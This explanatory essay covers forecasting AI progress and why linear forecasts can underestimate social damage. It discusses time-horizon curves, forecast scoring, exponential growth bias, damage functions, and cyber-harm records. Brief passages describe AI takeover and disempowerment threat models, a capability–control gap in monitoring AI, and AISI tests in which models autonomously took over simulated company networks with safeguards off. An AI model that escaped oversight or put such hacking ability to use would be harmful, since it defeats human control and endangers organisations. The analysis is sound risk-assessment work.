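The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. When one user set it to plain exponential on the model's website, the date for an automated coder (an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff) moved to 2042. The effect is smaller with Kokotajlo's settings. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, his preferred faster-than-exponential trend gives 2029 and a pure exponential gives 2034. If he also switches to the recent doubling time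 of about four months, the exponential gives 2030, one year later than his preferred trend.

In this model, "exponential" has the unusual meaning that each doubling of the horizon requires the same multiplication of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth in computing power and staff slows in the model, so each doubling takes longer, which helps explain how the date can move so far. Kokotajlo also doubts that he should hold everything else fixed. If horizons really grow exponentially, he would interpret them differently, and might change his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs.

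Kokotajlo prefers the faster curve for a theoretical reason. If some future AI outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite, so the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't establish when that growth begins, and Kokotajlo did not think the speedup since 2024 was the start of it. He thought a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some with no theoretical reason to do so. In December 2025 he thought progress would probably slow within a year or two.

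The forecasts have since moved quickly back toward earlier dates. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's later report on Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speedup in progress from AI by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that even AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

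They responded by running several methods side by side. Their target this time is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human ones.

- A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, at the recent pace, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters.
- An exponential extrapolation of the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028.
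- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- The AI Futures Model gives February 2027, if the group keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

The linear method gives an earlier date than the exponential one. The two methods extrapolate different quantities, so readers can infer little about a forecast's date from the type of curve it uses.

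The agreement among these dates offers limited reassurance, because the methods rely heavily on the same few months of data from Anthropic. The last method discards simulations that disagree with new data, which is sound if the model's equations are right and the world happened to follow one of its less likely paths. But when something happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, the equations themselves become suspect, and the surviving simulations may match the data for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, as well as 1.7 in November, pushed the forecast later.

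Forecasters can skip this modelling and use a default rule, but the rule uses much less information. The AI Futures Project itself uses a version of Lindy's law, which holds that the longer a trend has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue, to decide how far to trust METR's trend. It says it would extend the trend for at least a few years, but would not confidently extend it for thirty.

### How recent forecasts turned out

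Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have produced good forecasts.

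| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

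The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's count, AI first did so in September 2026. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected AI's ability to have new ideas to lag further behind its ability to answer hard questions with known answers.

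Todd traces his own errors to two of the choices above. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert to the older one, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between them, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread scores that rise along a logarithmic curve, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is about as big an improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Under the item-response formula behind the ECI, this correction holds at low scores, where each equal step in capability multiplies the score by roughly the same factor, but not near the top.

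A METR researcher also made the first mistake. The forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon. At the rate since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, the horizon would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

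Todd's scoring is good evidence that forecasters put too much weight on the older, slower trend, but weaker evidence that they will keep underestimating AI. The benchmarks, the time horizon and the revenue figures all responded to the same burst of progress, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to four. Anyone who guessed high would have scored well over this period, whatever their reasons. Not every forecast was too low, either. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

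### Testing and weighting curves

Testing a curve on data that the forecaster did not use to fit it, as Epoch AI did, guards against flexible curves that fit noise. This checks the growth rate better than the shape of the curve. Six months after April 2026, a constant doubling time of 131 days gives a time horizon of 42 hours, while a doubling time that shrinks by 10% with each doubling gives 43. Tests of six-month forecasts could not distinguish these two curves, although their dates for reaching a horizon of one working year differ by almost eight months. Testing forecasts two or three years ahead would help, but the record of AI progress is long enough for only a handful of separate tests of that length.

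When several curves remain plausible, a forecaster can keep them all and give each a weight. The probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is then the total weight of the curves that reach it by that date. Averaging the curves' dates doesn't work, because some curves never reach the milestone. Four of the seven curves in the forecast table reach a working month by the end of 2027, so equal weights give a probability of 4/7, or 57%.

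New measurements then change the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

Here *d* is the number of doublings between a curve's prediction and the measurement, and *s* is the standard error, which is about 0.51 doublings if the 95% interval runs from half the measurement to twice it. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. For example, METR later found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete tasks of about a working week, which can be treated as a measured horizon of 40 hours.

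| Curve | Prediction for September 2026 | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 89 days | 52 hours | 14% | 15% |
| Exponential, 131 days | 36 hours | 14% | 19% |
| Exponential, 196 days | 27 hours | 14% | 11% |
| Shrinking doubling time | 36 hours | 14% | 19% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 35 hours | 14% | 18% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours | 30 hours | 14% | 14% |
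| Straight line | 22 hours | 14% | 5% |

The straight line loses about two-thirds of its weight, and the probability of a working month by the end of 2027 rises to 71%. But the measurement barely distinguishes between the curves that matter for the long run, which are the 131-day exponential, the accelerating curve and the higher S-curve, so their relative weights still come from the forecaster's initial beliefs. Starting with equal weights isn't neutral, because three of the seven curves are nearly identical until 2027, and adding three more like them would push the result further towards them without any new evidence.

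The AI Futures Project also weights methods. Each forecaster assigns weights to separate forecasts from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons, and the group's model combines them. Kokotajlo was struck that in August all three methods produced nearly the same date for him. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the parameters without knowing one another's results.

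Weighting the models on a list doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for unknown mistakes. He gave a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 2027 to 2085. The later acceleration suggests that he moved his median in the wrong direction, but the wide range still fairly reflected how uncertain the model's forecast was.

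It also helps to say in advance what would count against a forecast, as Kokotajlo did in the same document. He would shorten his timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen them if it only doubled. AI 2027 goes further by describing events and numbers month by month, so its creators can grade it as time passes. By August 2026 they judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered.

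Such a test has to name a date by which the rival curves will have diverged. The 131-day exponential predicts a horizon of 110 hours in April 2027, so measuring several models near 55 hours that month would be strong evidence against it. Those measurements would not show which curve should replace it, because the 196-day exponential predicts 58 hours for that month and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours predicts 57. The 196-day exponential reaches a working month in January 2028 and the S-curve never does, but their predictions do not differ by more than a factor of two until early 2028.

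Some people have to act before the curves separate. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would reject any plan that assumes there will be time beyond 2027, and any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

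## Why linear models can underestimate social damage

How much harm a planner should expect depends not only on when AI will reach some time horizon, but also on the damage function, how widely people use AI and how well they protect themselves. Warnings about exponential growth often leave out these other factors. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that people expect linear change while AI grows exponentially, so society and policymakers risk underestimating the disruption. They calculate that, with a doubling every seven months, AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

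The 1,000-fold figure is growth in METR's time horizon. By the five-point rule, the same progress is a gain of about 50 points on the ECI. Predicting great disruption because AI is "1,000 times as capable" therefore assumes that damage rises with time-horizon hours rather than ECI points, which may be true but needs its own argument.

There are several such arguments. They are independent of one another, and each works only under certain conditions.

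### Misjudging exponential growth

People are bad at extending exponential growth in their heads. In March 2020, during Switzerland's first coronavirus lockdown, Schonger and Sele asked 459 Swiss university students about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day and estimated, without a calculator, how many there would be after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median estimate was 15,000. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day gives about 8,600, so the median estimate was much closer to linear growth than to the correct answer.

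Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, since an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975. Participants saw a pollution index that grew about 2.7-fold a year for five years, and predicted its value in 1979. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the answers were less than half the correct value, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it. However, Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study seriously flawed and a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth.

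*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that participants' answers in these early experiments fitted an exponential rather than a straight line, but with far too small a growth factor. People behaved as if they had multiplied the exponent by a factor *β*, typically below 0.2. At 0.2, 1,000-fold growth looks like about fourfold growth (1,000^0.2).

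Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, ran a more careful test. They paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to ten questions about investments, and let them use any tools they liked. Their model gives each person an accuracy *α* between 0 and 1. With a growth rate of *i* per period, someone with accuracy *α* believes that one dollar grows over *T* periods to

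(1 + *αi*)^*T* + (1 − *α*)*iT*

When *α* is 1, the formula gives correct compound growth, and when *α* is 0, it gives a straight line. About a third of the sample had an *α* of 0, and 96% underestimated compound growth to some degree. Neither education nor a graph designed to help made a difference. The model was built for interest rates, but setting *i* to 1 applies it to successive doublings. After ten doublings, true growth is 1,024-fold, but someone with an *α* of 0.5 would expect 63-fold growth, and someone with an *α* of 0 would expect 11-fold.

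The bias is also linked to costly financial decisions. A 1983 survey asked Americans how much they would pay in total for $1,000 of furniture bought in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that would be. The most common total was $1,200, which implies a yearly rate of 35% because the buyer owes less after each payment. The most common rate people gave was 18%. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, by Stango and Zinman, found that fewer than 1% of respondents gave a rate that matched their own total, and that over 99% of the wrong rates were too low. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences. Levy and Tasoff point out that this measure rests on one unpaid question, which requires several steps of arithmetic and some idea of normal interest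 rates, but they found the same link to savings with their own test.

Researchers studied this bias during the coronavirus pandemic, when the stakes were real. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants had underestimated the outbreak's growth, by 46%, and not simply its size. In Ryan and Evers's (2021) coronavirus study, participants also generally predicted too little growth.

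The way growth is presented makes a large difference to people's estimates. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was correct. Lammers and colleagues told all participants in another study that cases were doubling every three days. Those who worked through the next fifteen days in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated the final number directly, and they were more willing to support social distancing. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers badly underestimated an epidemic on charts with a linear axis, but did so much less on charts with a logarithmic axis.

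METR already uses the formats that work best, doubling times and a logarithmic axis. Professional forecasters also fit curves with software. The superforecasters who underestimated AI in Todd's scoring can presumably calculate compound interest, and more likely erred because they doubted the trend would continue. Such doubt is not a bias in itself, because many real exponentials turn into S-curves, as epidemics do. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, which compares AI sceptics to people who dismissed the coronavirus when there were only a few hundred cases outside China, concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than for the virus.

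None of these experiments used data on AI. They are good evidence that voters and officials will underestimate an exponential if they judge it by eye, but they provide little evidence about specialists. Underestimating growth leads to underestimating damage only if the growth continues and damage rises with the quantity that is growing.

### Convex damage and uncertainty

Even a forecaster who gets the average right can underestimate damage. Suppose damage equals capability squared, and capability in some future year is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Its average is 2, and putting 2 into the damage function gives 4. But the two possible amounts of damage are 1 and 9, which average 5. For any squared damage function,

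expected damage = (average capability)² + variance of capability

and a planner who looks only at the central forecast leaves out the variance, which here is 1. The general rule is Jensen's inequality. Uncertainty raises expected damage if the damage function is convex and makes no difference if it is a straight line. If each further unit of capability does *less* harm than the one before, uncertainty lowers expected damage.

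Uncertainty about the growth rate can also lead to underestimates of damage, even if the damage function isn't convex. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours and doubling times of 89 and 196 days are equally likely. After two years, the horizon is either about 4,700 hours or about 210, an average of roughly 2,500. A planner who averages the number of doublings instead forecasts about 1,000 hours. If damage is proportional to the horizon, this forecast underestimates expected damage by a factor of about 2.5.

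Climate economists have argued for decades about how sharply damage accelerates as the planet warms. In the 2016 version of William Nordhaus's DICE model, damage rises with the square of global warming. Martin Weitzman had earlier proposed a function with a second, much steeper term. The table compares both functions with a straight line from zero through Nordhaus's value at 2°C, showing damage as a percentage of world income.

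| Warming | Straight line | Nordhaus | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 2.8% | 8.5% | 50% |

These damage functions are indistinguishable at 2°C, but two of them differ by a factor of six at 6°C. Weitzman's 50% was a judgement, since no modern economy has experienced 6°C of warming. S-curves present the same difficulty because early data hardly constrain the ceiling. AI forecasters are in a worse position than climate economists because they have no agreed measure of AI progress comparable to temperature.

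So is the damage from AI convex? One reason to think so is that a more capable system can do more harm each time it goes wrong. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a simple version:

expected harm = *ε*·*r*^*t*

Here *ε* is the proportion of the time that a model misbehaves on a benchmark, and *r* is the factor by which the harm from one instance grows each year. Suppose developers halve *ε* every year, from 8% to 1% in three years, while the harm per instance triples every year (*r* = 3). Expected harm then grows by half each year and is 3.4 times as high after three years, even though the benchmark results steadily improve.

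A percentage can't reflect this growth because it has a fixed maximum and counts every instance equally. But the result depends on *r*, which Fogelson and colleagues do not estimate. If harm per instance grew by only 50% a year in this example, expected harm would fall by a quarter each year.

### The cost of speed

Damage can also depend on how fast a change comes. Suppose AI displaces ten million workers. If two million lose their jobs each year for five years, they compete for the same vacancies and training places. If half a million lose them each year for twenty years, more of them can find something. One way to express this is to make each year's adjustment cost proportional to the square of the number displaced that year. With *N* workers displaced evenly over *T* years, the total is

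*T* × (*N*/*T*)² = *N*²/*T*

so the five-year transition costs four times as much as the twenty-year one, although the same people lose the same jobs.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that yearly damage rises with the square of the number of displaced workers. If damage rises with the 1.5 power of that number instead, the fast transition does only twice as much damage as the slow one. If each displaced worker adds the same amount of damage regardless of how many others there are, the speed of the transition makes no difference.

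Where crowding does matter, a linear forecast can underestimate the damage even when it gets total displacement right. Suppose displacement doubles each year for five years, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a total of 31, and each year's damage is proportional to the square of that year's displacement. A planner who correctly expects 31 units but spreads them evenly will expect 6.2 a year. The squares add up to 341 on the true path, with 256 of that in the last year, and to 192 on the even path, so the planner underestimates the damage by 44%.

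Slow institutions have a similar effect. Suppose laws and safety practices always lag AI capability by two years. If capability rises by 10 points a year, they are always 20 points behind. If capability doubles every year, they cover 2 units when AI reaches 8 and 4 units a year later when it reaches 16, so the gap grows from 6 units to 12. The ratio of capability to coverage stays at four to one, so how alarming the gap looks again depends on the scale.

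In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a capability–control gap as AI's capability minus society's capacity to monitor, restrict and interrupt it. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, that a widening gap can still leave existing safeguards with enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. A faster curve is a reason to check particular safeguards, but it doesn't prove that they have failed.

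### Thresholds

Some harms barely exist until AI reaches a certain level of capability. For example, an attack might need ten steps in a row to succeed, each with the same independent chance of success. The last column extends a straight line through the first two rows.

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
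| 70% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 2.1% |

The AI improves by the same ten points in every row, but at 90% the attack succeeds about 16 times as often as the straight line predicts. The same compounding that lengthens time horizons also increases harm.

A strict threshold is harder still to forecast, because the harm is zero on one side of it. Fogelson and colleagues give several examples of dangerous abilities where most of the harm may come from crossing a fixed level, such as reliably helping someone to reproduce a software vulnerability, automate a phishing campaign or get through the key steps towards a biological weapon. A record of zero incidents below that level doesn't show how near the level is, and a linear or exponential model fitted to that record will predict zero incidents indefinitely.

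Forecasters can do better by testing the ability directly. In the ten-step example, someone who measured the success rate at each step could calculate the risk at a 90% success rate per step without waiting for an attack. The method requires knowing the steps, so it works less well for harms nobody has thought of.

Thresholds don't always make linear forecasts too low. Fogelson and colleagues note that once a model can reliably do the dangerous task, further improvement may matter much less. A forecaster who extended a straight line from the jump in harm would then predict far too much additional harm. A threshold also requires someone who wants to do harm and lacks only the ability. If would-be attackers are short of laboratory equipment or money, the harm may not appear when the model gains the capability.

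### Feedback between systems and institutions

Testing AI systems one at a time can miss harm that arises from the way they interact with institutions. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of AI misinformation that weakens institutions, which then oversee AI less well. Suppose an initial shock does one unit of damage, and every unit of damage weakens oversight enough to let through another *L* units. The total is

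1 + *L* + *L*² + *L*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *L*)

as long as *L* is below 1. At 0.5 the total is 2 units, and at 0.9 it is 10. The loop became less than twice as strong, and the damage became five times as large. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and something outside the loop has to stop it. Every link here is linear, so a researcher who studied each one separately would find nothing unusual.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) criticizes current regulation on the basis of this kind of interaction. Many governments sort AI systems into risk categories, with stricter rules for the riskier ones. Paz argues that companies respond by splitting up or relabelling products to avoid the strict categories, or by passing the risk on to their customers. Compliance then rises while the harm moves to where regulators watch less closely. A system that is low-risk alone can also become dangerous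 as part of a larger decision process.

The paper offers an argument but no data on how often this happens. It makes a convincing case that a regulator should not add up risks one product at a time, but it doesn't establish that the true total is higher than the sum. Feedback can also reduce harm. If each unit of damage alarms people enough to prevent half a unit of further damage, *L* is −0.5 and the total is only 0.67. Paz describes loops that dampen the original change as well as loops that reinforce it. A linear forecast is too low only if the reinforcing loops are stronger, and finding that out requires measuring both kinds. His proposal to simulate policies before adopting them is a sensible start, but a simulation needs the same measurements.

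### Harm when progress is slow or stops

Serious damage is possible even if AI progress is slow, because linear growth also crosses thresholds. If a dangerous ability lies 30 ECI points above today's best models, AI that gains 15 points a year reaches it in two years, and AI that gains 5 points a year reaches it in six. The slower pace gives people four more years, which help only if they use them to prepare.

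An S-curve may also level off too late to prevent serious damage. If time horizons stopped growing at 1,000 hours, people who predicted a plateau would be right, but AI could still do month-long projects. Whether a plateau brings safety depends on how capable AI is when progress levels off, which has to be forecast separately from whether progress will level off at all.

Existing abilities also keep spreading after the best models stop improving. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. How far costs would fall depends on why the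 best models had stopped improving. If developers had run out of money, better chips and algorithms would still make old abilities cheaper. If chips and algorithms had stopped improving, training costs would stop falling too, although more people could still start using existing models.

Fogelson and colleagues prove a more general result about the gap between a leading developer, whose spending on computing power grows exponentially, and a developer on a fixed budget, which benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. The gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure of performance that has a maximum, but on many measures without a maximum it never closes. The next table gives an invented example in which the leader's error rate on a fixed set of tasks halves every six months and the other developer's halves every year. The last column uses the rule that the length of task a model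 can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate.

| Years | Leader's success rate | Fixed-budget developer's success rate | Leader's task length, compared with the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | the same |
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 2 times |
| 2 | 97% | 88% | 4 times |
| 4 | 99.8% | 97% | 16 times |
| 6 | 99.99% | 99.2% | 64 times |

By year six, the smaller developer is far behind on task length but has almost caught up on the fixed tasks. If the harm comes from one of those fixed tasks, the developer's lag on longer tasks does not prevent it. A government that had to supervise three companies at the start might have to supervise hundreds. The theorem applies to the long run, and the gap on fixed tasks can widen at first, as it does in the first year of this example.

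Damage may be hardest to notice when it is slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden leap or AI takeover. Governments and companies have to pay attention to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. The paper argues that as AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and voting and consumer choice become less effective. If people lost 2% of their remaining influence each year, they would have about half of it left after 34 years, though no single year would look like a crisis.

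The 2% is illustrative because "influence" has no accepted unit, and a steady decline is not enough to support the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to overrule the AI, the option to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define the loss of influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it. A forecaster should therefore track both how much people have delegated and whether they can still reverse it. Neither depends much on which growth curve AI follows.

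### How damage can level off

A linear model can also predict too much damage. Many harms have a natural maximum, because a worker can lose a particular job only once and a thief can't steal more than there is. Suppose each unit of AI capability displaces half of the remaining workers in an occupation. The first unit displaces 50% of the original workers and four units displace about 94%, but extrapolating linearly from the first unit gives 200% for four.

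Defenders can also use AI. A model that is better at finding software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps programmers repair the flaws first. If damage depends on the attackers' ability divided by the defenders', and both double, damage stays the same. A forecast based only on the attackers' tools would then be too high. Fogelson and colleagues caution that attack and defence may draw on different abilities, which need not improve together. Their result on how abilities spread cannot determine which side gains.

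People also adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given level and spread of AI capability without changing the AI itself. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful or risky way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write targeted phishing emails to steal a company's secrets. Adaptation acts on the last three steps.

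| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | In the phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Defence | Initial harm from that use | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit access to sensitive files |
| Remedy | Wider effects of the initial harm | Keep false documents on the servers, so that stolen files are less useful |

The effects of these measures multiply. If each one halves what gets through to the next step, only an eighth of the damage remains, and the number of attempted attacks could grow eightfold without increasing the damage. Remedies can in principle more than offset the damage. Bernardi and colleagues note that people who lost their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn.

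Harmful trends have reversed before. In the United Kingdom, the number of smokers and the number of pedestrians hit by vehicles both rose and later fell. Anyone who had extended either trend during its rise would eventually have been badly wrong. Speed limits and road-safety campaigns, not just more careful pedestrians, contributed to the fall in pedestrian deaths. But people had years to respond to cars and cigarettes, which did not become several times more powerful in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption therefore matters a lot for damage, because slow adoption would give institutions decades to respond.

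Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation without claiming that it will keep up with AI. One of their reasons is that the alternative, controlling which models people build and release, gets harder as more developers can afford to build them. Users can also cheaply remove some safeguards once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

### When a linear forecast is too low

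Whether damage outruns a straight line depends on the growth curve and the damage function together. This table holds use and protection fixed.

| Capability over time | Damage function | Damage over time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Proportional to capability | Straight line |
| Linear | Square of capability | Accelerates |
| Exponential | Proportional to capability | Exponential |
| Exponential | Logarithm of capability | Straight line |
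| Exponential | Levels off at a maximum | Levels off |

In the fourth row, time horizons grow exponentially, yet a linear forecast of damage is exactly right. Exponential progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear forecast to fail.

In practice, use and protection change too. In the simplest case, damage is a product:

damage = harm per use × number of uses × share of harm that protection fails to stop

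Suppose the harm per use would grow by 50% a year without protection, and the number of uses grows by 30% a year. If people reduce the unprotected share by 40% a year, damage still grows by 17% a year, since 1.5 × 1.3 × 0.6 is 1.17. If they reduce it by 50% a year, damage falls by 2.5% a year. Protection has to keep improving by a large percentage every year to stop damage from growing, and a single round of new rules would only delay the growth.

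A linear forecast will be too low if severity and use keep multiplying faster than protection can offset them. It will also be too low if AI crosses a threshold that could not be seen in past data, if reinforcing feedback outweighs dampening feedback, or if crowding makes a fast transition more damaging than a slow one. The size of the error depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. If damage grows by 17% a year, a straight line that repeats the first year's increase gives 2.7 times today's damage after ten years, but the true figure is 4.8 times. At 50% a year, the line gives 6 times and the true figure is 58 times. After two years, the lines are too low by only 2% and 11%.

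## What the record of harm shows so far

Few organisations have counted the harm from AI for long enough to fit a curve to it. The best records are of cyberattacks, for which several countries publish monthly or yearly figures. The evidence on jobs, persuasion, biology and AI-made music is thinner, and some of it comes from single experiments. We can still ask whether each kind of harm rose in proportion to AI's ability, faster than it, in a sudden step or hardly at all.

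### Hacking ability in tests

The most abrupt change came in a test of whether AI models can take control of simulated company networks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds these networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest one, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but the next generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

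However, one network is one task, and a model's results on a single task tend to be all or nothing, as they usually were in METR's data. A moderate gain in ability can therefore turn "never" into "always". Tests with many separate tasks give a better idea of the size of the gain, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
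| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success at least doubled on the first three levels, which is a large improvement for one generation but much smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%.

Results on an earlier, weaker AISI network, which takes 32 steps to take over, show gradual progress behind another apparent jump. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22, a 38% increase. Opus 4.6 never completed all 32 steps, while Mythos Preview did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. With about ten attempts per model, the difference in full completions could be luck. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would still go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

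The underlying trend looks exponential. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Predicting when a model would first beat the hardest network would have required knowing both the right rate and how difficult that network was.

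Progress also continued after the success rate reached 100%. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. More attackers can afford a cheaper attack, but the success rate could not rise any further to reflect this.

The test is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, the network was small, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might achieve more with the models than the models achieve alone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

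### Attacks on British organisations

The NCSC's yearly figures do not follow the growth in AI's hacking ability. This table combines numbers from HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

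| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC helped to manage | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In the last of these years, AI's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks grew about sixfold if AISI's trend held. Over the same year, reports to the NCSC rose by 6% and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. A straight line through the first two years would have predicted 319 such incidents in 2026, and an exponential curve would have predicted 468. Both predictions were too high, the exponential one by more, though two data points are too few for a serious forecast.

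A fall from 204 to 80 is too large to be random variation in independent incidents. Stricter grading by the NCSC, better protection, or attackers moving to other targets could explain it. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that certifications under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20%, and enrolment in the NCSC's early-warning service rose by 52%. Neither figure shows that these schemes prevented serious incidents.

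*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, just after that year ended. The NCSC considers these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without AI tools. "Marked" isn't a number, so we can't compare the rise with any curve.

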